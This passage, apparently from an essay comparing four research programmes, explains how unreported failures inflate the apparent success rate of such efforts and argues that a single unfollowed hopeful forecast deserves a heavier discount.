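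Programmes that nobody reports on are the hardest gap to correct for. If 2 of 20 groups succeed in building a theory of this kind, and half of the 18 failures publish nothing about their attempts, a reader sees 2 successes in 11 attempts and concludes that 18% work, when the true figure is 10%. The four programmes here are also unusual in having written enough for anyone to compare them. If a small group has published one hopeful forecast and no follow-up, that forecast deserves a heavier discount than those of any of the four.
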